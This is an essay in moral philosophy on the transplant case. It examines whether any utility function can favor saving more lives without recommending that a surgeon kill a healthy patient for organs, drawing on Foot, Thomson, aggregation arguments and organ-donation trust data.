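# Specifying a utility function that saves lives without killing a patient for organs

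## The transplant case and what a utility function has to do

The transplant case is a thought experiment in moral philosophy. A surgeon has five patients who will soon die without new organs, and the only way to get the organs in time is to kill a healthy patient who has come in for a check-up. Almost everyone who hears the case thinks the surgeon must not kill the healthy patient, and philosophers often use the case as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being.

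The case also poses the problem of designing a utility function that serves the goal of saving lives without recommending that the healthy patient be killed. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and whoever follows it chooses the option whose outcome has the highest number. An obvious function to start with counts the people left alive. It assigns 5 to killing the patient and 1 to leaving him alone, so it recommends killing him.

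### Where the case comes from

The case grew out of an argument about abortion. The British philosopher Philippa Foot wanted to test the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic moralists had used in that debate. The doctrine holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm one merely foresees, even when it would be wrong to aim at the same harm as an end or a means. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, compared pairs of cases that most people judge differently even though the numbers are alike. In one pair, the driver of a runaway tram can steer away from five workmen and onto one, and a judge can stop a mob from killing five hostages by having an innocent man executed. In another, doctors withhold a scarce drug from one patient because the same dose will save five, and Foot compared this with killing people for "spare parts for grafting",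 or killing one individual to make a serum from the body.

That is the whole transplant case in Foot's paper. It has no surgeon and no exact number of patients, only "several dangerously ill people". Foot explained the difference by saying that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. She did not claim that the stricter duty always takes priority, and she left open what might be right when the balance of good and evil is more lopsided.

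The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson developed the sketch into a full case. Her first version, from 1976, appears in the lecture notes *Thomson's Other Method of Trolley Cases*. A surgeon named David has five patients. One needs a heart, and the others need a liver, a stomach, a spleen and a spinal cord. All five have the same fairly rare blood type, and David learns by chance of a healthy person who has it too. Thomson asked why David may not cut this person up for organs when a trolley driver may turn a trolley from five people onto one. She called this puzzle the trolley problem. Lillehammer writes in *The Trolley Problem*, a Cambridge collection of essays, that the transplant case soon replaced Foot's judge as the standard contrast to the driver.

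The fullest version is in *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985), a law review article with the same title as the later collection. In this version, two patients need a lung each, two need a kidney each and one needs a heart. The surgeon is so good that the transplanted organs "always take". The five will die unless they get the organs today. A young man in excellent health, with exactly the right blood type, has just arrived for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks whether he will give up his organs, and he says he is sorry, but no.

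Each of these details removes a way of avoiding the question. Because the organs always take, nobody can object that the operation might fail and kill a sixth person without saving the five. The deadline rules out waiting for another donor, and the blood type makes this young man the only match at hand. His good health matters because people judge differently when the victim is going to die anyway. Foot described a group of cavers who will drown in rising water unless they use dynamite on a fat man stuck in the exit. She thought it reasonable to use it if he would otherwise drown with them. Because the young man refuses, nobody can treat his organs as a gift.

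Many retellings add that no one would ever suspect the surgeon, and some credit this detail to Thomson, but it is in neither her 1985 article nor her 1976 statement of the case. If the killing came to light, frightened patients might stay away from hospitals and die of untreated illness, and a utility function that counts lives would have to include those deaths. Adding secrecy limits the case to the killing and the five rescues, so nobody has to estimate these later effects.

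Thomson wrote that everybody to whom she had put the case said the surgeon may not operate. She was relying on conversations rather than a survey, but few philosophers have disputed that the reaction is common. *Case Study 2* (2007), a Harvard course handout, presents the case to students as "a canonical counterexample to utilitarianism". Its wording combines the rare blood type from Thomson's 1976 version with the lungs, kidneys and heart from her 1985 version, which is roughly how the case now circulates.

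### Outcomes, utility and expected utility

An outcome is what would be true if the chooser took a given option. We can choose how much to include in an outcome, and the choice matters. A narrow outcome includes only the later effects, in this case that five people are alive and one is dead. A broad outcome also includes the act itself, so it would add that a surgeon killed the one who died. A utility function can take either kind as input.

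To maximise is to take the option whose outcome has the highest number. If two options tie at the top, the function permits either. When the chooser does not know which outcome will follow, the usual rule is to maximise expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is the option, o ranges over its possible outcomes, p(o | a) is the probability of o if the chooser takes a, and U(o) is the utility of o.

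Suppose the surgeon is less skilled than Thomson's, and each transplant has only an even chance of success. Let utility be the number of survivors among the six people. Operating kills the healthy patient and saves each of the others with probability 0.5, so its expected utility is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. Refraining leaves one survivor, so its expected utility is 1. Operating has the higher expected utility whenever the chance of success is above one in five, so counting survivors leads to the killing even if the surgeon is far from perfect.

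The word "utility" has two established meanings, and confusing them makes the problem look either trivial or impossible. Decision theorists use it to describe what a chooser prefers. If someone's preferences are consistent enough, we can assign numbers to outcomes so that the person always prefers the option with the higher expected number. These numbers describe only the chooser's preferences. A surgeon who would rather let all five patients die than kill a healthy man for his organs has a utility function, in this sense, that ranks the operation last.

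Utilitarians have traditionally used "utility" differently, to mean a measure of how well people's lives go. The surgeon's preferences count only as one person's feelings among many. If five people would each gain about as much from living as the sixth would lose from dying, the operation produces more total utility in this sense, even if the surgeon hates the idea.

A utility function meant to guide the surgeon only has to assign outcomes numbers that someone could defend as a basis for choice. It need not describe preferences that anyone already has or measure well-being alone. Well-being is an obvious thing to include, and the main dispute is whether anything else belongs in the function.

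### The two demands

The utility function must rank killing the healthy patient below not killing him. It must also rank saving more lives above saving fewer when this doesn't require killing anyone, as in Foot's scarce drug case.

Either demand is easy to meet alone. A function that gives every outcome the same number provides no reason to take the patient's organs, but also no reason not to, since all the options tie. A function that scores only how much rest the surgeon gets does better at protecting the patient, because operating is hard work and so ranks last. But under the same function, the surgeon would go home without giving anyone the scarce drug. A function that counts survivors favors giving the drug to the five, but it also favors killing the patient for organs.

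The demands conflict as soon as the function depends on nothing except how many people live and die. Write U(5, 1) for the utility of an outcome with five alive and one dead, and U(1, 5) for the reverse. Giving the drug to the five requires

U(5, 1) > U(1, 5)

and sparing the healthy patient requires

U(1, 5) > U(5, 1).

No assignment of numbers satisfies both demands, so a utility function that meets them must depend on some further difference between the cases.

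A utility function should be tested on more than the case that prompted it, because a function could meet both demands through an exception written only for surgeons and organs. Such a function would explain nothing, and it would fail at the next case of the same sort.

### Four test cases

Four cases, slightly adapted from Foot and Thomson, make a reasonable test. All four have the same number of survivors.

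| Case | The choice | Survivors | Common verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | Give a scarce drug to five patients, or give all of it to one | 5 or 1 | Save the five |
| Switch | Turn a runaway trolley from five people onto one, or let it run on | 5 or 1 | Turning it is permissible |
| Transplant | Kill one healthy patient and save five with the organs, or let the five die | 5 or 1 | Do not kill |
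| Prevention | Kill one person and so stop other people from killing five, or refuse | 5 or 1 | Do not kill |

A function that counts survivors ranks the first option highest in every row. Most people accept that option in Rescue and Switch but reject it in Transplant and Prevention.

**Rescue** tests whether the function still includes the goal of saving lives. Foot thought it plain that the doctor should save the five. Her colleague Elizabeth Anscombe, in a reply printed directly after Foot's paper, was not convinced. She asked which of the five could complain of being wronged if the doctor gave the whole dose to one other patient who needed it. Their only claim to the drug, she argued, was that it not go to waste, and it did not. She granted that "because they are more" is a good reason for helping the five, but denied that a doctor who ignores it acts badly. A function that gives the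 larger rescue a higher number requires the doctor to save the five, so the second demand builds in Foot's view on this point.

**Switch** tests whether a utility function forbids too much. In Foot's original, the driver will kill five people if he does not steer away. Thomson replaced him with a passer-by who finds a switch beside the track and, like the surgeon, has to choose between killing one person and letting five die. Thomson thought the passer-by may turn the trolley, though she found people divided on whether turning it is required. Lillehammer notes that she later denied it is permissible, so this verdict is less secure than the one on Transplant.

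A utility function can make turning the trolley optional only by giving both options exactly the same utility. If each additional life saved also adds utility, putting one more person on the main track breaks the tie and makes turning required. The fair test is therefore only that turning the trolley should not rank below letting it run.

The function has to give the right verdict in **Transplant**, but not everyone accepts the common verdict that the surgeon should not kill the patient. Act-consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if no other act open to the agent would have a better outcome. Utilitarianism is the version that ranks outcomes by total well-being. Some act-consequentialists accept that the surgeon should kill, provided that the case is as described and nothing else follows from the killing. They can leave the function that counts lives as it is, but anyone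 who rejects their verdict and still wants to use a utility function has to revise it.

**Prevention** comes from Foot's worry about threats. She wrote that if only the numbers matter, a "mad murderer" who keeps his promises could make it our duty to kill one innocent person by threatening to kill two. In Thomson's example, a villain will bring a ceiling down on five people unless someone sends lethal fumes into the room of a sixth. Thomson thought most people would say that we may not give in.

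Her argument for that verdict builds on Transplant. If saving five lives does not justify killing one person, it hardly helps that the killing would also keep five murders off the villain's moral record. Thomson accepted that killing five people is worse than killing one. But she denied that this settles what a third person may do, because killing five is not among that person's options. A utility function has trouble separating those two judgments. If it assigns lower utility to an outcome with five murders than to an outcome with one, and the only way to avoid the five is to commit the one, then maximizing utility requires committing the one.

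## Counting survivors or measuring well-being

Killing the healthy patient maximizes a function that counts survivors, but someone who wants to save lives could count other things, such as rescues, deaths averted, years of life ahead, or those years adjusted for the patients' health.

To compare them, suppose that all six people in Transplant are thirty. Thomson's surgeon never fails, so suppose too that the five recipients live as long as other people their age. An American thirty-year-old has an average of 50.3 years left to live, according to *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026).

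| Quantity | Operate | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescues performed | 5 | 0 |
| Survivors | 5 | 1 |
| Deaths averted, minus deaths caused | 4 | 0 |
| Years of life ahead | 251.5 | 50.3 |
| Quality-adjusted years ahead | 206.2 | 50.3 |

A quality-adjusted life-year is a year of life multiplied by a weight for health, where 1 is perfect health and 0 is being dead. The last row uses a weight of 1 for the healthy patient and 0.82 for the recipients. *Predicting EQ-5D-3L utility values from clinical data* (Bonnemains, Foucher and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.82 as the average from questionnaires completed by 2,787 French kidney recipients. The average may be different for heart and lung recipients, but no plausible weight would close the gap.

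Operating scores better on all five quantities. The number of rescues is the worst of them, because a surgeon can raise it by putting people in danger. If he poisons five visitors and then gives them the antidote, a function that counts only rescues scores this as highly as saving five dying patients.

Counting deaths averted removes that incentive, provided we compare each option with what would happen if the surgeon did nothing. The five visitors were not going to die, so he has averted no deaths. But we also have to subtract the deaths he causes, or the function will rank killing two healthy people to save one sick one above doing nothing. Once we subtract them, the score is the number of survivors minus the number who would have survived if he did nothing. That second number is the same for every option, so the options rank just as they would if we counted survivors.

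### Life-years

Real transplants don't always succeed. Hart, Schladt and Snyder, in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, give survival rates for Americans who received organs between 2017 and 2019. Five years after the operation, 85.9% of kidney recipients, 80.6% of heart recipients and 60.0% of lung recipients were alive. Thomson's patients need two kidneys, two lungs and a heart, so the expected number alive after five years is

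2 × 0.859 + 2 × 0.600 + 0.806 ≈ 3.7.

If the surgeon doesn't operate, at most one of the six will be alive then, so operating still scores far higher on a count of survivors.

Counting life-years makes the comparison much closer, because the healthy patient may have many years left. If he is thirty, he loses 50.3 years, so the five recipients must live just over ten more years each, on average, to outweigh his loss. If their years are given a quality weight of 0.82, they need a little over twelve each.

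Schnitzler, Whiting and colleagues (2005), in *The life-years saved by a deceased organ donor*, estimated that a donor whose organs all went to patients added 55.8 years of life, spread over six recipients. According to Arias and colleagues' tables, an American aged twenty-five has 55.0 years left on average and one aged twenty has 59.7. With these figures, a surgeon maximizing a utility function that adds up life-years would kill a healthy patient of twenty-five but spare one of twenty.

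The estimate is probably too low for Transplant. It covers patients from 1995 to 2002, and one-year survival after transplantation has since risen for every solid organ, according to the American College of Surgeons in *Transplant Survival is Improving, But Organ Shortages Persist and Limit Access* (2026). Schnitzler and colleagues also compared recipients with patients who expected a transplant soon, while Thomson's five will die today without one. But the average donor supplied only 2.9 recipients and added 30.8 years of life. At that rate the surgeon would spare most patients under fifty and kill older ones.

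These estimates change how many years the recipients must gain before the function recommends killing the healthy patient. With any of them, he is safe only as long as he has more years ahead of him than other people could gain from his organs, and he loses that protection as he ages or as more patients join the waiting list.

Counting life-years also changes which option ranks higher in Rescue. Suppose the one patient is twenty and the five are eighty. An eighty-year-old has 9.4 years left on average, so the five have 47.0 between them, fewer than the twenty-year-old has, and the function ranks giving the drug to the one higher. Some people will accept that, but the function then no longer always ranks saving more lives above saving fewer. Bonnemains and colleagues found that a history of diabetes was associated with a quality weight about 0.09 lower, so a function that uses such weights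 would rank saving a patient without diabetes above saving an otherwise identical patient with it.

### Theories of well-being

Life-years and quality weights are rough measures of how good a life is for the person living it. Perhaps the function favors killing the healthy patient because it relies on these measures, and a function based on a better account of well-being would not.

Philosophers usually group accounts of well-being into three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

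The three families disagree about many lives, but in Transplant each of the six people stands to lose the rest of their life. Let w be the well-being each would have in that time, according to whichever theory we prefer, and suppose it is the same for all six. Operating produces 5w and refraining produces w. The choice of theory affects the size of w, but 5w is greater than w as long as w is positive.

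We can make the stakes unequal by adding to the story. The healthy patient may have an especially strong desire not to die on an operating table, or the five may be so horrified by how the surgeon got their organs that they never enjoy life again. These facts count under a theory of well-being that includes desires or pleasure. But they protect the healthy patient only if his loss exceeds the five gains combined, and we have no reason to think it does in Thomson's case. Fear among other patients would also reduce well-being, but it doesn't arise here because the killing is secret.

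An objective list could also include not being killed by another person, so that the surgeon's victim would lose more than someone who dies of heart disease. This could work if the extra loss were large enough, but it amounts to including the killing in the outcome as a loss to the victim's well-being.

### The Argument for Best Outcomes

A short argument shows that operating has the better outcome even if we never add one person's well-being to another's. Many critics of utilitarianism object to such sums because nobody experiences the total, but rejecting them would not change which outcome is better.

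Philosophers devised the argument to address rescue cases. Gustafsson (2021), in *Utilitarianism without Moral Aggregation*, calls it the Argument for Best Outcomes. He credits it to Frances Kamm (1993) and follows a more formal version by Iwao Hirose (2001). Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, found it in a 1981 paper by Brook and Schwimmer, who mentioned it as an objection to their own view.

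The argument uses three principles:

- **Anonymity:** swapping which people fare well and which fare badly makes an outcome neither better nor worse.
- **Dominance:** an outcome that is better for someone and worse for nobody is better.
- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.

Here 1 means living out the rest of one's life, 0 means dying now, and P1 to P5 are the five sick patients. The argument compares the surgeon's two options with a third outcome, Swap, in which only P1 survives.

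| Outcome | Healthy patient | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Operate | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

1. Refrain and Swap are equally good, by Anonymity. Each has one survivor, and they differ only in whether it is the healthy patient or P1.
2. Operate is better than Swap, by Dominance. P2, P3, P4 and P5 live instead of dying, and the other two fare the same.
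3. Operate is therefore better than Refrain, by Transitivity.

Anonymity balances one person's life against one other person's, and Dominance compares each person only with themselves, so neither step uses a total.

The result ranks outcomes but doesn't by itself tell the surgeon what to do. Lee (2016), in *Against Hirose's Argument for Saving the Greater Number*, points out that Hirose also needs the premise that it is at least *prima facie* right to bring about the best consequence. Because the premise is only *prima facie*, it leaves room for a duty not to kill. But a surgeon who follows a utility function that matches this ranking will operate.

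Because the argument needs so few assumptions, it applies to many functions that their supporters designed as alternatives to adding up well-being. Leximin, for example, compares the worst-off person in each outcome, then the second worst-off if there is a tie, and so on. The worst-off person has 0 in both Refrain and Operate, but the second worst-off has 0 in Refrain and 1 in Operate. Leximin therefore ranks Operate higher and recommends the killing, even though it does not add up well-being. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) includes a proof that leximin satisfies Anonymity and Dominance, along with a strong ban on trading one badly off person's gain against many better-off people's losses.

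Giving extra weight to the worse off, without leximin's absolute priority, doesn't help the healthy patient either, and if anything hurts him. Parfit (1978) argued in *Innumerate Ethics* that we should decide who is worst off by looking at whole lives, including past suffering. If the five have been ill for years, they have the stronger claim to priority.

Subtracting inequality from total well-being doesn't change how the two options compare, because both have the same inequality on a measure due to Larry Temkin. The measure, which Muñoz describes, adds up the gaps in well-being between every pair of people. In Refrain, the healthy patient is better off than five others, which makes five gaps of size 1. In Operate, those five are better off than him, which also makes five gaps of size 1.

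Maximin avoids the conclusion. It ranks outcomes only by how the worst-off person fares, and that person has 0 either way, so Refrain and Operate rank equally. But Brooks (2002) notes in *Saving the Greatest Number* that maximin also ranks saving one person equal to saving two. It violates Dominance and gives the doctor in Rescue no reason to save the larger group.

### When the healthy patient has more to lose

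The argument assumes that all six people have the same amount at stake. In a real hospital the healthy patient might have fifty good years ahead, and each recipient perhaps twelve. Then Refrain and Swap differ in more than who survives, so Anonymity doesn't apply.

Gustafsson shows that the three principles leave such cases open. He uses leximax, which compares the best-off person in each outcome first, then the second best-off, and so on. Leximax satisfies Anonymity, Dominance and Transitivity. It would also spare the healthy patient, because his fifty years exceed anyone else's twelve. But it is a poor choice for a function meant to save lives, because it would save one person with fifty years ahead instead of a million with forty-nine.

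To settle unequal cases, Gustafsson adds a principle he calls Supervenience on Individual Stakes. Take two pairs of outcomes, and suppose each person gains or loses exactly as much in moving between the outcomes of one pair as in moving between those of the other. Under the principle, if the outcomes in one pair are equally good, so are those in the other. Here is his argument with one healthy patient and two sick ones:

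| Outcome | Healthy patient | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In A the surgeon refrains, and in E he operates and the recipients do fairly well. C and D are equally good because they differ only by a swap between the healthy patient and P1. Moving from C to D lowers the healthy patient's well-being by 2, raises P1's by 2 and leaves P2's unchanged. Moving from A to B has the same effects, so A and B are equally good too. B and D are equally good because they differ only by a swap between the healthy patient and P2. E is better than D for both sick patients and no worse for the healthy one, so it is better overall, and therefore better than A.

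That is also the utilitarian ranking, since E contains 6 units of well-being and A contains 4. Gustafsson proves that for any fixed, finite population of two or more people, his four principles rank outcomes exactly as total well-being does.

His proof starts with two outcomes that have the same total and repeats two steps. It sorts the people in each outcome from best off to worst off, which Anonymity allows. Then it subtracts the lower of each person's two levels from both outcomes, which the new principle allows. Eventually everyone is at zero in both outcomes, so the original two were equally good. If the totals differ, we can replace each outcome with one that has the same total shared equally. Everyone is then better off in the outcome with the larger total, so that outcome is better by Dominance. The theorem also covers risky choices if we use each person's expected well-being.

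The new principle is open to dispute, and Gustafsson doesn't present it as self-evident. It implies that a gain of 2 matters as much for someone who already has plenty as for someone who has nothing. An egalitarian can object that A is more unequal than B, while C and D are equally unequal, so the two pairs differ in a way that matters.

Rejecting the principle on those grounds doesn't protect the healthy patient. Suppose we favor the worse off by adding up the square roots of each person's remaining years. His fifty years then count for √50, or about 7.1, and five recipients with two years each count for 5√2, which is the same number. This function therefore favors the operation if each recipient would get slightly more than two years, while a simple sum of years would require more than ten.

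### Denying that more is better

Someone could instead reject the idea that saving five people is better than saving one. In 1977, the philosopher John Taurek argued that a rescuer who can save either one stranger or five others has no duty to save the five, and he saw no sense in adding up different people's losses. He said he would flip a coin to give everyone an equal chance.

Parfit replied that we already understand sums of suffering within a single life. Someone can judge that fifty minor headaches would be worse than one migraine, and mean that the headaches would involve more suffering. If fifty people have one headache each, "more suffering" still means the same thing. Parfit also thought that equal concern for everyone leads directly to counting: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

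Muñoz finds Taurek's conclusion hard to believe, but he denies that equal concern refutes it. He compares the dispute to a choice between voting rules. Under majority rule, one option beats another if more people prefer it, while under unanimity rule it does so only if everyone prefers it. Both rules treat voters as equals, because it never matters who casts which vote. Parfit's view resembles majority rule, and Taurek's resembles unanimity rule, where no group, however large, can outvote a single person. Muñoz conjectures that no argument from neutral premises will settle which view is right.

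Muñoz suggests that Taurek should resist the Argument for Best Outcomes by rejecting Anonymity and calling Refrain and Swap "on a par". Neither is better, but they are not exactly equal, since losing one person's life is a different loss from losing another's. Any improvement to one of two exactly equal outcomes makes it better than the other, whereas outcomes on a par may remain so after a small improvement to one. So Operate can be better than Swap without being better than Refrain. Muñoz adds that Kamm and Parfit, who both think numbers count, also regard different people's lives as on a par.

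Tenenbaum reaches a related view from Kant's claim that people have dignity rather than a price. In *Can't Kant Count?* (Tenenbaum, 2023), a woman is wading towards a drowning baby when a lifeguard phones to say that two other babies are drowning in a pond nearby. Tenenbaum thinks she may carry on and save the first baby. He argues that we can trade up from one pair of shoes to a better pair, but not from one child to two. However, he thinks a rescuer who has not yet committed to saving anyone should save the larger group.

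If all this is correct, Refrain is no worse than Operate, so the surgeon may leave the healthy patient alone. But Operate is also no worse than Refrain, so a surgeon who goes by the ranking alone may kill him. Taurek was writing about whom to help. Nothing he wrote implies that killing is permissible, but the prohibition on killing would have to come from something other than his view of numbers.

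Lee's objection to the argument has the same limitation. Lee argues that Dominance is attractive because it never counts a change as an improvement if it makes someone worse off, and that combining it with Anonymity removes this protection by hiding who is made worse off. Without the combination, Refrain and Operate are incomparable. Lee suggests tossing a coin when rescues are incomparable, but in Transplant that would mean tossing a coin to decide whether to kill a man.

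A utility function cannot represent parity anyway, at least not with a single number for each outcome, because two numbers are either equal or unequal. To forbid the killing while respecting Dominance, the function needs

U(Refrain) > U(Operate) > U(Swap).

So the function must rank the outcome where only the healthy patient lives above the one where only P1 lives. If the function takes into account only how well each person fares, this ranking looks like favoritism towards the healthy patient.

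### Adding facts about how people die

A better reason for ranking Refrain above Swap depends on how Swap could come about. Brooks objects that the middle outcome in Hirose's version of the argument is not a real option, because the rescuer in his example can reach a boat with one person aboard or a boat with two, but cannot save just one of the two. Thomson's surgeon, however, could bring about Swap by killing the healthy patient, giving P1 an organ and letting the other four die.

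Under Anonymity, killing a man to save exactly one patient is as good as leaving him alone. Few people would agree, even among those who are unsure about killing one to save five. We can avoid this conclusion by including causes of death in the outcomes. In Refrain, five people die of disease. In Swap, four people die of disease and the surgeon kills one. The two outcomes now differ in more than who fares well, so Anonymity no longer implies that they are equally good, and the argument fails at its first step.

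Recording who was healthy at the start has the same effect, since the survivor in Refrain was healthy and the survivor in Swap was sick. A function could, for instance, value the survival of anyone who was not already in danger more than five ordinary survivals. That would protect the healthy patient, but it would also protect the person on the side track in Switch, who is in no danger until someone turns the trolley. The function would then rank turning the trolley below letting it run, which fails the test for that case.

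One more case shows that better information about well-being cannot solve the problem. Suppose the healthy patient suddenly falls ill before the surgeon has done anything. He needs the hospital's entire stock of a drug, which could instead save the other five. This is Rescue with the six people from Transplant. If the surgeon treats the five, the sixth patient loses the rest of his life and they keep theirs, as in Operate. If the surgeon treats the sixth patient, everyone fares as in Refrain.

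The conflict between the two demands therefore arises for any function that depends only on the six people's well-being, as well as for counts of the living and the dead. If maximizing such a function means giving the drug to the five, it also means killing the healthy patient for his organs. This holds for sums, leximin, leximax and even functions that favor some of the six by name. It also holds under every theory of well-being, unless the theory treats being killed as an extra loss, because the man loses the same years of life whether he dies of an illness or the surgeon kills him.

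## Fear, distrust and the other later effects of a killing

Many utilitarians deny that the function needs repair, because a killing in a hospital would affect more than the six people in Transplant. They argue that fear would keep other patients away from hospitals and some would die as a result. Once those deaths are included, a function that counts lives already forbids the killing. In their view, it seems to recommend the killing only because the story leaves those deaths out.

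### How large the effects must be

Let p be the probability that other people discover the killing, and let L be the number of additional deaths if they do. The operation gains four lives either way, so its expected advantage over refraining is

4 − pL.

The killing therefore causes a net loss of life whenever pL is greater than 4. If L is 10,000, which is about one person in 34,000 in a country of 340 million, the break-even chance of discovery is 1 in 2,500. At the survival rates of American transplant recipients, the net gain from operating after five years is about 2.7 lives instead of four, and the break-even chance falls to about 1 in 3,700.

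This reply does well on the other test cases. Giving a scarce drug to five patients instead of one frightens nobody, so the function still favors the larger rescue. It also still favors turning the trolley, since few people would avoid railways because a passer-by had done so. In Prevention, killing the one person would show other villains that threats work, so the deaths from later threats also count against the killing.

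However, the reply protects the healthy patient only if p and L are large enough, and both are matters of fact.

### What happened to organ donation in the United States

No country has had a publicized case quite like Transplant, but several have had scandals that made people doubt transplant doctors. The most recent began with a young man in Kentucky who collapsed after an overdose in October 2021. HRSA (2025), the federal agency that oversees transplantation, reconstructed the case from medical records. The man's family had agreed to withdraw life support and donate his organs, but over the next two days he began to wake up. He wiggled his toes on command, and hospital staff objected that continuing would be "euthanasia". Staff wheeled him to the operating room anyway, where he shook his head and wept. A hospital physician then refused to continue, and the man survived.

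The agency also examined 351 cases in which someone had authorized donation but the donation never took place. Its parent department, HHS, announced in July 2025 that 103 of the cases had concerning features. In 73, the patient had neurological signs incompatible with donation, and at least 28 patients may not have been dead when the procurement process began. The review left out every donation that went ahead, so these counts can't give an error rate for donation in general. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), hospitals stopped the planned retrievals, so these cases were not killings.

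People still left the donor registries. *The New York Times* had published its own investigation the day before the announcement, and within days more than 2,500 Californians had removed themselves, according to *Message from our CEO* by Donate Life California, the state's registry. Center for Health Journalism's *The Health Divide* reported more than 4,200 removals in a week in Texas and more than 2,500 in a month in Arizona, that state's highest ever. *Withdrawals from deceased donor registries* (2025) quotes a letter from the trade group for organ procurement organizations, the nonprofits that recover organs from dead donors, calling it the largest spike in removals on record.

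In *When Headlines Hurt*, Biziorek, Shami and colleagues cite a figure of 20,000 donor registry removals for July 2025. They also compared Google searches about leaving the registry in the week before and the week after nine media events. Searches spiked five times, and four of the spikes came on the day of a negative story or soon after. Nobody has a full national count of removals, because states run most of the registries and, as KFF Health News points out, no federal rule requires them to report removals uniformly.

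Donations also fell, from 15,937 dead donors whose kidneys were recovered in 2024 to 15,274 in 2025, with the decline beginning in June, according to Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026). AOPO (2026), the procurement trade group, described it as the first annual fall in deceased donation in 14 years. But hospitals discarded fewer kidneys, so transplants from dead donors fell by only 218, and living donors provided 102 more kidneys than the year before. The net loss was 116 kidney transplants, according to the analysis quoted in *Transplant problems and public support for organ donation* (2026). Transplants of all organs reached a record of more than 49,000 in 2025, according to ABC News' *US moves to shut a Kentucky organ donation group, citing safety failures* (2026).

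It is hard to say how much of the fall was due to distrust. The Kidney Transplant Collaborative, the nonprofit behind the kidney analysis, lists damaged public confidence and registry withdrawals as likely causes, but adds that procurement organizations may also have become more cautious under investigation. If they turned down doubtful donors, some of the fall reflects better protection for patients. In October 2024, months before the federal findings, AOPO (2024) was already warning that new registrations had declined in 80 percent of the states that consistently reported them. Someone who leaves a registry in July is also very unlikely to die by December in circumstances that allow donation, so the effects of the withdrawals themselves may take decades to appear.

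Fear of being left to die for one's organs was common before the summer of 2025. HRSA's *2025 National Survey of Organ Donation Attitudes and Practices* (2025) surveyed 10,008 people between September 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 93% supported donation, but among people explaining in their own words why they hadn't registered, 16% said they were worried that doctors wouldn't treat them in an emergency. A recent rule change, reported in Stein's *Are you an organ donor?* (2026), may not reassure them. It lets American transplant teams approach a family before the family has decided whether to continue life support.

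### Germany and Britain

In 2012, investigators found that doctors at several German hospitals had falsified medical records to move patients up the waiting list for livers. The number of deceased organ donors in Germany fell from 1,200 in 2011 to 1,046 in 2012 and 876 in 2013, and stayed low for years.

Donations had started falling before the scandal, from 1,296 in 2010, although the decline long seemed to be simply a result of lost trust. *Decline in Organ Donation in Germany* (2018), by Kevin Schulte and colleagues, used national hospital records and found that the number of patients who could have become donors rose by 13.9% between 2010 and 2015. It concluded that donations fell mainly because hospitals were identifying and reporting fewer of these patients. The scandal may have made hospital staff less willing to raise the subject of donation, but that is different from public fear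 and wouldn't make sick people avoid doctors.

In England, families' consent to donation has tended to rise and fall with public opinion of the health service. The correlation was 0.73 in a preliminary analysis cited in *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation*. Both fell after the pandemic, so a third factor could have lowered them.

In 2000, a British jury convicted Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, of murdering his patients, and a public inquiry later identified 215 victims. In opinion polls over the following years, about nine in ten Britons still said they trusted doctors to tell the truth. People seem to have regarded Shipman as one murderer who happened to be a doctor. They might react differently to a surgeon who killed a patient to treat others, since surgeons at any hospital short of organs would have the same motive.

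### What the figures show about L

We can put these losses into the formula by pretending that each missing organ or transplant cost one life.

| Loss | Size | Break-even chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| All US kidney transplants, 2025 compared with 2024 | 116 | 1 in 29 |
| US kidney transplants from dead donors | 218 | 1 in 55 |
| Organs from the 663 missing US donors | about 2,200 | 1 in 555 |
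| Organs from the 324 missing German donors, 2013 compared with 2011 | about 1,000 | 1 in 250 |

The third row uses the 2024 average of 3.35 organs recovered per donor, from Hart and colleagues. The fourth assumes three organs per donor.

All four numbers are probably too high as estimates of the deaths from these scandals, because distrust caused only part of each fall, and most people who miss out on a kidney stay on dialysis and may get another offer. They could be far too low as estimates of L, because no surgeon in either country had killed anyone for organs, and because the figures leave out patients who avoid hospitals altogether. The utilitarian reply relies mostly on that avoidance, which donation statistics can't measure.

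The evidence supports the claim that people respond quickly to news of this kind, but it doesn't support an estimate of 10,000 deaths or any other particular number. If L were only 116, a function that counts lives would rank operating above not operating for a surgeon with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being caught.

The protection also weakens as the number of people saved grows. Suppose L is 10,000 and the chance of discovery is 1 in 1,000, so the expected loss is ten lives. Killing one patient to save five then lowers utility, but killing one to save twelve raises it.

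### Why a surgeon should not trust the calculation

Another utilitarian argument doesn't need a precise value of L. A surgeon who concludes he can kill a patient in complete secrecy is probably wrong. He may have overlooked a nurse, a relative or an audit of the hospital's records. He may also want to save his own patients so much that he underestimates the danger.

Suppose that many surgeons each become convinced that they could kill a patient for organs without being discovered. If each discovery causes 10,000 deaths, the killings save lives overall only if fewer than one in 2,500 of these surgeons is wrong. Few people are that reliable about anything complicated, let alone a crime they have never committed. A surgeon who knows this should distrust his estimate of p even if he can't find a flaw in it.

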